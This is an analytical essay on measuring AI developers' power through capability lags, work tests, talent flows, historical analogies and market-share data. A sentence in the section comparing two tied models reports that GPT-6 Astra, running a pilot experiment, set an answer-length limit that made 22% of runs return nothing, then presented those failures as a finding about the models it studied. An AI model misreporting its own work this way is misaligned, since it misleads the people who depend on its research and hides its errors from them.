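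Finally, every public lag leaves out models that developers keep to themselves. What matters for power is when each developer had the capability, so the measured lag needs an adjustment:

True lag = measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 13 days before the public got it, and must have had the model in-house for longer. If a leader holds its models back for three months and a follower for two weeks, a lag of three months between their public releases means an actual lag of five and a half. A growing delay before release may also be a warning sign.

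### Two models that tie on an index

Epoch AI tested how well its index predicts useful work by giving models tasks its own employees do, such as designing graphics, planning research and studying data centers. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October results. Six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks, with their own workspace and no human help, and Epoch AI graded the work by the standards it uses for staff. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average.

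Epoch AI published another round in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on the ECI.

The index and the work test measure different abilities, because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, while Epoch AI's tasks require judgment. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length in a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. A single index score can also hide opposite strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but behind it on software engineering (164 to 167).

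The 17-point gap is uncertain because the test has only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models varied by about 25 points from task to task, the average would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Fable 5.2 would probably still be better at Epoch AI's work, but perhaps only slightly. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Kan and colleagues' test, although they found it weak in software engineering. An analyst should therefore choose the test closest to the outcome at issue. For example, an analyst who wants to know which developer's research will speed up most should give more weight to Epoch AI's tasks than to a mathematics score.

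Small differences in capability matter most near the point where a model's work becomes acceptable. If a model meets 65% of the requirements, a person still has to find and fix the rest. Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A developer that is slightly ahead can automate a whole task while its rival's model still needs supervision.

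### Sputnik

The best-known case of people mistaking a lead in one capability for general superiority is the reaction to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on October 4, 1957. A month later it launched a half-ton satellite carrying a dog. In December the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed when the rocket exploded on the launch pad. Many Americans concluded that Soviet science, schools and industry had overtaken their own. The physicist Edward Teller compared the defeat to Pearl Harbor, and in 1958 Congress passed a large education spending program.

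The United States launched its first satellite on January 31, 1958, 119 days after Sputnik. It could probably have done so earlier, because an army team had tested a suitable rocket in 1956, but the government had given the job to a navy program. Like a lag based on public releases, the 119-day gap reflected what each side had chosen to do, which was less than it was able to do.

Soviet rockets could lift heavier loads than American ones until 1964. This advantage came partly from a weakness, because Soviet nuclear warheads were heavier than American ones and needed a bigger rocket to carry them. The United States was ahead in electronics, computers and the number of its nuclear weapons, and its economy was more than twice as large. Measuring only satellites would have put the United States four months behind, and measuring only lifting power would have put it years behind, but neither figure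 described the overall balance.

### DeepSeek and the gap since 2025

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1, a figure that excluded earlier research. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips.

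By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3, the previous month but had not released it. The fear about chips was wrong too. OpenAI more than tripled its compute in 2025, and by that summer Nvidia was worth more than before the crash.

The gap has moved up and down since then:

| Date | Lag of open-weight models | What it measures |
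|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 71 days | Llama 3.1 405B at release, Progress Index |
| January 2025 | 130 days | DeepSeek-R1 at release, Progress Index |
| Most of 2025 | 6–10 months | Cybersecurity, AISI |
| October 2025 | 3 months | Average on the ECI |
| January–May 2026 | 4 months | Average on the ECI |
| July 2026 | 95 days | Kimi K3 at release, Progress Index |
| July 2026 | 4–7 months | Cybersecurity, AISI |
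| October 2026 | 6–7 months | Cybersecurity, Epoch AI |
| November 2026 | 64 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, Progress Index |

The Progress Index suggests that the best Chinese releases have been getting closer to the frontier since R1, but *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around R1's release and larger afterward. Epoch AI's averages of three months in 2025 and four in 2026 are too close to settle the disagreement.

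The measured lag between open and closed models can depend on the test. By one measure, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched OpenAI's GPT-4o 71 days after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. On four other benchmarks, SemiAnalysis found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, a lag of about seven months.

Forecasts that the gap would close have done badly. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts in July thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. Instead, American developers released a series of stronger models in September. Dborin's *Prediction* used a plot of the lag to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

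It is clearer that the followers' models have become more useful. SemiAnalysis notes that R1 saw little valuable use, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are used for real work. A follower can stay three months behind for years and still become much more important, because its models become good enough for more jobs.

### Does a lead of months give power?

The argument that such leads vanish is strongest when applied to a single capability. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding flaws in software. By June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that freely available models had closed the gap. Epoch AI's index suggests this was an exaggeration, since GLM-5.3 was still five points behind Mythos Preview in October. But Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six recent versions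 of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. That may be good enough for an attacker, and Anthropic had no way to prevent such use.

Leads over other closed developers are even shorter. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and Google matched Fable 5.1's ECI score within six weeks. A developer that used its lead to raise prices would soon lose customers. Kimi K3.1 Pro already costs a quarter as much per token as Fable 5.2.

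On the other side, Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Each advantage is temporary, but a developer that is always three months ahead can keep charging the customers who need the best model and keep using that model for its own research. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may also gain a more lasting advantage by training directly on feedback from their users, which a company that gives its models away may never see.

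Both arguments can be right, because a lead gives power only if its holder can use it before rivals catch up. A three-month lead is too short to make most large companies change suppliers, but it is ample time to find and exploit flaws in a rival's software. It may also be long enough to train the next model with the help of the current one. As AI does more of the research, a lead of a given length should become more valuable.

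A general capability index was a poor guide to earning power in the one case that is easy to check. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 149.9 on the ECI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7, by Epoch AI's later calculations. OpenAI had first reached Anthropic's level with GPT-5 the previous August, so Anthropic was almost five months behind. Yet Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter. Businesses were buying a lot of AI for coding, where Claude was popular, and a general index gives coding no more weight than its share of the tests.

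## Counting and weighing talent

A developer's talent is harder to count than its chips. The important number is how many of its people can improve a frontier model, and no published source gives it. Analysts instead use staff totals, job postings, research papers, retention, pay offers and moves between companies.

### Headcounts, postings and papers

Epoch AI's company database contains 51 staff counts, each labeled as covering a whole company or one division. For Google it uses DeepMind's staff, because Google has many other businesses. This makes comparisons uneven, because OpenAI's total includes its lawyers and salespeople, while much of DeepMind's support comes from Google employees outside the division. Epoch AI also tries to count only permanent, full-time staff, so a developer whose own employees label its training data looks bigger than one that pays contractors to do it.

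Staff counts also go out of date, because companies report them less often than revenue. When Epoch AI calculates revenue per employee, it assumes that staff numbers kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. If a company's staff had been tripling every year but growth slowed to a doubling every year after the last count, the estimated headcount would be 22% too high six months later.

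Commercial databases can be much further off. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* lists 464 people in December 2025, with an average salary of $75,500. OpenAI already had 770 employees in 2023, according to The Information. The page probably misses employees who give their employer as OpenAI rather than OpenAI OpCo, the name of a legal entity.

Job postings are more current, and Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's every day. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up 12% of Anthropic's open roles in March and 7% of OpenAI's. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 chip-design postings were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 postings, including around 50 in research and 200 in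 sales and related jobs. A developer's staff can therefore grow quickly while its research team grows slowly.

A job posting shows what a company wants, but Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single listing might lead to one hire, ten or none. A daily archive shows when a listing disappears, but not whether the company filled the job or gave up. Postings are also a poor guide to the hiring of the most sought-after researchers, who seldom apply through a careers page. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made them offers personally, according to OODA Loop.

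Years of experience are a poor measure of ability. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that American developers asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience and Chinese developers for 1.6. Almost half of that gap disappears if we count only postings that specify a number of years. The rest may reflect a different hiring strategy, since DeepSeek's chief executive says the company hires for ability.

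Publications have become less useful for comparing developers because frontier developers keep much of their best work secret. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* counts authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Google ranked first in 2022, and Peking University ranked first in 2025. Chinese universities have become stronger, but secrecy could also lower Google's rank without Google losing any researchers.

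### Why researchers don't simply add up

A few people seem to produce a large share of important research. ARI's *The Weakest Link* calls the concentration of elite researchers arguably the most important talent factor, citing the teams behind the transformer (the design underlying today's language models) and OpenAI's GPT series as examples. In 1926, the statistician Alfred Lotka found a similar concentration in scientific publishing. The number of authors who had written n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², so for every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two and one had ten. If nobody wrote more than 100 papers, the 6% of authors with at least ten would account for 45% of all papers.

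Papers are a crude measure of value, and frontier developers hire so selectively that their researchers may differ less from one another than Lotka's authors did. But employers pay as if the differences were large. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学*, an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (2026), describes a study of about 42,000 American AI researchers. Annual pay rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million for the top 1% in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 for the top 1% in universities.

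Researchers also carry tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down. In AI, it includes which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. When a researcher moves, the new employer gains this knowledge, but the old one keeps most of it if enough colleagues stay. A move from a leader to a follower can therefore shrink the follower's lag without slowing the leader.

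Compute limits what each researcher can do. Under Tadepalli's formula for research progress, in which labor has an exponent of 0.55, doubling the number of researchers with the same chips makes progress 46% faster. Each researcher then has half as many chips and contributes 27% less than before. If a rival hired away a tenth of a laboratory's researchers, all of average ability, the laboratory's progress would slow by only about 6%, because the remaining researchers could use the chips of those who left.

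Unlike chips, researchers can also resist their employer. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI's rebellion phase*, report that a small group of elite researchers now challenges executives at OpenAI and other developers and complicates their negotiations with the US government. A developer that depends on such people has less freedom to act than one would expect from its talent.

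### Who hires from whom

Researchers who move between rival developers often know things about both that outsiders don't, so their choices may be more informative than headcount. Fortune (2026) reports figures from the research firm Zeki Data on how many researchers and advanced engineers joined each developer for every one who left. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports retention figures from the investment firm SignalFire, which the table compares with Zeki Data's ratios.

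| Developer | Arrivals per departure | Hires from 2021 to early 2023 who stayed two years |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |

DeepMind comes last on arrivals per departure but nearly first on retention. Its ratio had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, so some of the difference is a recent decline that the older retention data can't show. The ratio also depends heavily on growth:

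Arrivals ÷ departures = 1 + (staff growth ÷ share of staff who leave)

If 10% of staff left each company in a year, a ratio of 2 would mean that staff grew by 10%, and a ratio of 22 would mean growth of 210%. Anthropic has grown that fast before, from 85 people to 300 in 2023, so its researchers may be no more loyal than DeepMind's.

Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so the retention sample probably included only about a hundred of its hires. Two more departures would then have erased its lead over DeepMind. Contracts can also keep people from leaving, and Fortune (2025) lists strict noncompete agreements among the methods developers use to retain researchers.

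Moves between two companies are easier to interpret. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. If these are ratios of the number of people who moved, company size explains part of them. OpenAI had about 2.6 times as many employees as Anthropic in late 2023, so equal willingness to move would have produced a ratio of 2.6. The OpenAI ratio is about three times that, which still indicates a preference for Anthropic.

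This preference passes a small backtest, because it favored Anthropic about a year before the company overtook OpenAI in revenue, when OpenAI still had more compute. But Anthropic's revenue was already growing faster, and engineers may have moved because they expected its shares to rise, so the flow of staff may have been as much a result of Anthropic's commercial success as a predictor of it.

The latest prominent moves are away from Google. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had hired back from Character.AI in 2024, left for OpenAI. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) attributes a fall of more than 5% in Google's shares to the news, although interest-rate fears were also pushing markets down that week. Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for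 talent* reports that DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Much of that drop could be due to competitors opening offices in the region, even if they hired no one from DeepMind.

Lists of named researchers are less reliable than they look. In August 2026, the automated search service Keenable compiled two that nobody checked. *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* counts 26 researchers who went to Meta from OpenAI and DeepMind alone, while *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* counts only 27 moves among all the leading laboratories. Such lists favor people who are already famous or who announce their moves online.

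### Meta's 2025 hiring campaign

In 2025, Meta spent heavily to try to catch up with the leading AI developers. Its Llama 4 models, released that April, had disappointed many users. In June, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to run what became Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then offered very large pay packages to researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple.

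Altman claimed that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but he was not a neutral source because he was competing with Meta to keep them. Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, up to $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta called that description inaccurate. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* attributes such sums to a belief that talent had replaced compute as the bottleneck.

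The offers make more sense when compared with the cost of compute. Fifty recruits at $100 million each, spread over four years, would cost $1.25 billion a year, which is what Anthropic pays SpaceX for compute every month. For a developer that spends $50 billion a year on compute, a researcher who makes that compute 1% more productive is worth $500 million a year.

Meta hired Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, as chief scientist of its new unit, and Tulloch joined that fall. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, Meta's recruiting campaign also raised pay at other companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's offers because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented employees whom Meta hadn't approached.

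Meta found it harder to keep its recruits than to hire them. At least two went back to OpenAI within about a month, and xAI hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch delayed his departure until Meta had launched its Muse models and assistant in September 2026. Meta was still recruiting, though. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz joined in August after leaving OpenAI for Thinking Machines and then returning to OpenAI.

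In November 2026, about 17 months after the campaign began, Meta had no model in the top three on Artificial Analysis' index, despite its large research team and ample compute. OpenAI, which had lost researchers to Meta, was still in the top two.

Meta's hiring campaign is strong evidence that a company can use money to assemble a group of leading researchers within months, and that such a group doesn't guarantee first place within a year and a half. It is weaker evidence of how much the recruits contributed. Meta started the campaign because it was behind, and nobody knows how far behind it would be without them. Its management, data and choice of projects changed at the same time. The researchers who accepted offers may also have differed from those who refused, and new teams often need more than one generation of models to work well together.

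Thinking Machines had plenty of talent but far less money than the largest developers. Fortune (2026) reports that the company raised about $2 billion in 2025, and sees its loss of staff to OpenAI as a sign of how hard it is for new laboratories to compete. By August 2026, four of its co-founders had left within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

### Xerox PARC

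Keeping brilliant researchers isn't enough if their employer can't sell what they invent. Xerox, which dominated the office copier market, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. By 1973 researchers there had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a screen that could show pages as they would look in print. They also developed Ethernet, which offices still use to link computers. At least four people who worked at PARC in the 1970s later won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science.

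An analyst who measured talent or inventions in 1979 would have wrongly predicted that Xerox would lead personal computing. That year, Xerox showed its Alto computer to Apple's engineers in a deal that let Xerox buy Apple shares. Xerox did not release a commercial version, the Star, until 1981. A single workstation cost more than $16,000, and a useful office system required several machines. Apple's Macintosh, which used many of the same ideas, went on sale in 1984 for $2,495.

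PARC's researchers also took their knowledge to other companies. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, left to found the networking company 3Com. Charles Simonyi, who had worked on PARC's word processor, led the development of Word at Microsoft. John Warnock and Charles Geschke founded Adobe. Xerox had paid for much of the research, but other companies earned most of the profits in personal computing.

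PARC did pay for itself many times over through the laser printer, which Gary Starkweather developed there in the early 1970s. Xerox began selling a commercial model in 1977, and the business earned billions of dollars. The printer's success also helps to explain Xerox's failure in computers. A laser printer is close to a copier, so Xerox already had the factories, sales force and customers for it, but it had none of these for a cheap personal computer. The economist David Teece called such resources complementary assets, and argued in 1986 that their owners often profit more from an invention than the inventor does.

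Google nearly repeated Xerox's mistake. Its researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and one of them, Shazeer, helped build an early chatbot there. Kahn reports that Shazeer left in 2021, frustrated that Google was slow to turn the chatbot into a product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT the next year. But Google's chips, cash and billions of existing users helped it recover. An analyst estimating a developer's power should therefore count talent together with the compute and sales channels that can turn research into products people use.

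### When models do more of the research

One view is that talent will matter less as AI takes over research. If a model can think of an experiment, run it and interpret the result, a developer with enough chips can run thousands of copies. Hiring or losing a star researcher would then make little difference. Much of the tacit knowledge would be in the models and their records rather than in employees who can leave. On this view, research compute would become the best measure of a developer's research strength.

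The opposing view is that automation makes the few people who direct the models more valuable. If AI does half the work in a research project, each hour of human work supports two hours of research. If AI does 90%, each human hour supports ten, and a good or bad decision affects ten hours of work. This multiplier rises as the human share shrinks, then disappears if the share reaches zero. Talent could therefore become more important for several years and then quickly lose its value.

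AI might also affect junior and senior staff differently. ARI suggests that AI could reduce the need for junior engineers and raise the value of rarer talent, but that junior engineers might instead produce more by moving to other useful work. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) found that the collapse in engineering jobs that many people feared had not happened in the previous 15 months. This is some evidence that AI is not simply replacing engineers, but the report covers technology companies in general, which may get the most capable research agents later than AI developers.

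The disagreement is mainly about judgment, such as choosing which question to study and noticing when a result is wrong. None of the six models that Epoch AI tested in November met the standard it sets for its own staff, which favors the second view for now. Developers still compete for the people who might automate research. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left the company in the summer of 2026, and Axios cites a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves its successors. If that work succeeds, it could make researchers like her much less important to a developer's power.

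## Measuring deployment and market share

An AI developer could have excellent researchers and few customers, as Xerox did in personal computing. Deployment is the use of a developer's models by people and organizations. Market share is one developer's share of total users, prompts, tokens or dollars. In late 2026, OpenAI leads most counts of users, while Anthropic leads most measures of business spending.

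### Counting people

OpenAI reports weekly users (1.2 billion for ChatGPT) and Google reports monthly ones, so their headline figures can't be compared directly. A monthly count includes people who open an app only once that month, so it is normally larger than a weekly one. Google's Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users by late October, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). News reports often don't say whether a figure is weekly or monthly. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), for example, gives Gemini's figure as "1 billion users".

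The research firm Sensor Tower estimates monthly users for all the main assistants. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives the firm's May estimates as 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. But Alphabet's second-quarter figure for Gemini was 950 million, 44% higher. If Sensor Tower undercounted ChatGPT by the same proportion, ChatGPT had almost 1.6 billion monthly users, and its lead over Gemini is much larger than the headlines suggest.

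User counts also give the same weight to someone who asks one question a month and someone who works with an assistant all day. The audience-measurement company Comscore instead counts the prompts sent by 500,000 to a million people who let it track them. Guaglione (2026), in *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*, reports that ChatGPT's share of prompts fell from 70% in January to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30% and Claude's from 2% to 11%. ChatGPT's share could have fallen without any drop in its use. If the total number of prompts grew by 40% over those months, ChatGPT received as many in June as in January.

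Comscore's prompt shares cover only the United States, while more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). DeepSeek, which almost no American businesses pay, is among the leaders when usage is measured by time instead of prompts. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

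Google's reach is especially hard to measure because many people use its AI without opening Gemini. Guaglione reports that 39.4% of Google's desktop searches showed an AI-written summary in June, up from 25.8% the previous July.

### Counting tokens and business customers

Chatbot user counts miss businesses' use of models through APIs, the connections that let other companies' software use the models, so developers also report how many tokens their APIs process. Rijo puts Google's total at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times the level of a year earlier. WeRSM's *ChatGPT hits 800 million weekly active users* says OpenAI reported more than 6 billion tokens a minute in the fall of 2025, close to the 7 billion Google reported at the time.

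The same number of tokens can represent very different work. An AI agent rereads the same files and instructions many times, and developers store, or cache, this text and charge less for it. Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, found that the cached share of Google's token use is less than half that of its peers. This suggests that Google's models do less agent work than the raw token total implies.

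Ramp's payment records, which cover more than 85,000 American firms, are the best public evidence on business customers (Ramp, 2026). In September, 43.8% of these firms paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, 4.1% paid xAI and 0.3% paid DeepSeek. The count misses free tools and employees who use personal accounts for work. It probably also misses many companies that get Gemini with Google's office software.

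A count of paying firms gives a company with one subscription the same weight as a company with thousands of agents. Among firms that pay for AI, the median spends $15.70 per employee per month, and the top 1% spend about 600 times as much.

Ramp also tracks token spending at a smaller group of firms that use its software to manage it. Anthropic's share of that spending rose from 51.3% in late September to 60.5% four weeks later, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Ramp's totals imply that these firms used about 27% more OpenAI tokens than before and paid about 14% less for them. OpenAI's average price had fallen by 42%. Its share of token volume fell only three points, so an analyst who wants to know whether customers are leaving should look at volume as well as spending.

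The newest figures can change a lot. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that monthly spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August. Ramp warned that the results might change, and it has since revised the August figure to $8,568, which is higher than the July figure it first reported.

A survey by the venture capital firm a16z, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, found that 78% of technology chiefs at large companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so Anthropic had 56% as many customers as OpenAI. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) gives a similar ratio of 54% for January 2026, when 35.9% of firms were paying OpenAI and 19.5% were paying Anthropic. The a16z survey seems to contradict Ramp's later figures because its respondents were still looking ahead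 to 2026, and the market has changed since.

| Count | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users worldwide, May 2026 (Sensor Tower) | 1.1 billion | 662 million | 245 million |
| Share of US prompts, June 2026 (Comscore) | 50% | 30% | 11% |
| Share of US firms paying, September 2026 (Ramp) | 40.6% | 4.5% in January | 43.8% |
| Share of firms' token volume, October 2026 (Ramp) | 37.2% | 1.3% | 59.8% |
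| Share of firms' token spending, October 2026 (Ramp) | 35.1% | 1.9% | 60.5% |

Downloads are the usual measure for open-weight models, and they favor Chinese developers. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, found in 2025 that Chinese models had about 17% of new downloads over the previous year, slightly more than American ones. But an automated test and a company that serves a model to millions of people can each count as one download. Spending data offer a rough check. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 5.8% of firms that paid for AI in June used platforms offering hundreds of models, including open ones, and that 96.4% of those platform users also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. So far, American businesses seem to be adding open models to closed ones instead of replacing them, although Ramp can't see which firms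 run downloaded models on their own machines.

In a modest backtest against revenue, business adoption did better than user counts. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported in mid-May that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in Ramp's count of business adoption in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%. Run rates suggest that Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in the same month. Ramp's count therefore moved with revenue rather than ahead of it, but it was public before either company had finished the quarter. User counts did not show the change, because OpenAI led in users throughout. Extending the backtest would require accounting for a change Ramp made to its method in June, which Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) explains.

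### How use becomes power

Deployment most obviously adds to a developer's power by bringing in income, which pays for compute. But a large audience may bring in surprisingly little income. In February, ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million consumer subscribers, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026), so about one user in 18 was paying.

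AI developers also learn from how people use their models. When a programmer rejects a model's code or a test fails, the developer gets a clear example of what to fix. It learns much less from a chat about dinner plans. Tokens spent on difficult work should therefore be a better proxy for learning than the number of users, but only if customers allow the developer to train on their data. Many business contracts forbid this, so a developer may learn least from its highest-paying customers. Whether this learning can widen a lead depends on how much new use each improvement attracts.

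The third route, and the closest to Dahl's idea of power, is the dependence of customers who can't easily leave.

### Grading dependence

To grade a customer's dependence, an analyst can estimate how long it would take to switch and what it would lose by doing so:

Cost of leaving = one-off costs + weekly loss while switching × weeks needed + lasting loss from a worse substitute

Dividing the cost of switching by the customer's annual bill makes customers of different sizes comparable. Dependence is low if the customer can leave within days for less than a month's bill. It is moderate if leaving takes up to six months and costs up to a year's bill, and high if leaving takes longer or costs more. If time and cost give different grades, the higher one should count, because a rich customer may be able to afford a switch but not have time for it.

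Dependence on a consumer chatbot is usually low, because a person can switch to another app in a minute and loses mainly saved conversations and familiar habits. Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, reports that Claude's desktop conversations rose from 1.1 million in October 2025 to nearly 40 million in April, then fell to 22.3 million in June. Usage that grows this quickly can also fall quickly. Switching may be much harder for someone who relies on a chatbot for companionship, and a grade based on money would not reflect that difficulty.

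A coding tool is harder to replace. Suppose a company has 100 engineers and pays $500 a month for each, or $600,000 a year. Five engineers spend two weeks testing a replacement, and then everyone spends a day learning it and moving their settings. At $100 an hour, the testing costs $40,000 and the training costs $80,000. The total of $120,000 is a fifth of the annual bill, and the switch takes about a month, so dependence is moderate. If a competitor offered the same quality for 20% less, the savings would cover the cost of switching in a year. Customers have switched even from early leaders. The login company Okta (2026) describes GitHub Copilot's early lead in coding tools after 2022, but Anthropic still built a large coding business.

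Many firms have made switching even easier by paying both leading developers, since a firm with two working accounts can move much of its work in an afternoon. In Ramp's September figures, 43.8% of firms paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 55.9% paid for any AI, so at least 28.5% paid both (43.8 + 40.6 − 55.9). That is over half of the firms that paid for AI. In January, 16% of firms paid both, though the change of method in June makes the exact increase uncertain.

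At the other extreme, a government agency can find it very expensive to switch models. Suppose an agency pays $10 million a year for a model that helps 5,000 employees process benefit claims. Replacing it would take 18 months, including a security review, tests on old cases and connections to several aging databases, and retraining would cost $4 million. If the developer withdrew the model without notice and the employees worked 20% more slowly until the replacement was ready, the agency would lose the equivalent of 1,000 workers for 18 months. At $100,000 per worker per year, that is $150 million. Retraining brings the total to $154 million, about 15 times the annual bill.

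With 18 months' notice, the agency could keep the old system running while it prepared the new one. Its cost would then be the $4 million for retraining plus perhaps $15 million for paying two suppliers at once. Most of the developer's leverage in this example comes from its ability to leave suddenly, so a contract with a long notice period, or a second supplier that has already passed the security review, would remove much of it. An estimate of the agency's losses also doesn't include any legal power the government may have over the developer.

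An analyst can check such grades by watching what customers do when prices or models change. Ramp reported in September that some businesses had set cheaper models as the default for their staff. The most advanced models' share of tokens had fallen to 45% from a peak of 53% in August. These customers were able to move away from the most expensive models, though switching to a cheaper model from the same developer is easier than switching to a competitor.

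### Ding's argument about diffusion

Deployment matters for countries as well as companies. In his 2023 testimony to the US Senate, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's capacity to spread new technologies can predict its long-run growth better than its capacity to invent them. An invention raises productivity only when many businesses use it, and to do so they need engineers, training and links to researchers. A country can lack these even if its laboratories are excellent. Countries can also adopt inventions from abroad, and Ding cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from foreign knowledge. He also cites research in which measures of how widely information about new technology spread tracked later productivity more closely than patents and research spending did.

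Ding's main cautionary example is the Soviet Union, which had a large research budget. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* describes a comparison of countries across nine areas of technology, in which the Soviet Union ranked first at introducing innovations and last at spreading them through the economy.

In steelmaking, for example, traditional mills poured molten steel into molds to make ingots, then reheated the ingots and rolled them into slabs. Continuous casting makes slabs directly from molten steel, which saves energy and wastes less metal. The Soviet Union was an early user of the method, but by 1980 it made only 10.7% of its steel that way, compared with 59% in Japan. Soviet mills produced about 148 million tonnes of steel that year and Japanese mills about 111 million, so Japan made roughly four times as much steel by continuous casting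 despite its lower total output. Soviet managers had little reason to switch quickly, since stopping a mill to install new equipment could make them miss their production targets.

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) also discusses the opposite case of the United States in the late 19th century, which adopted new industrial methods widely while Europe still led in much of science. Ding then applies the argument to China, dividing the indicators in a global innovation ranking into innovation and diffusion. China's average rank was 13.8 for innovation and 47.2 for diffusion, compared with 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States.

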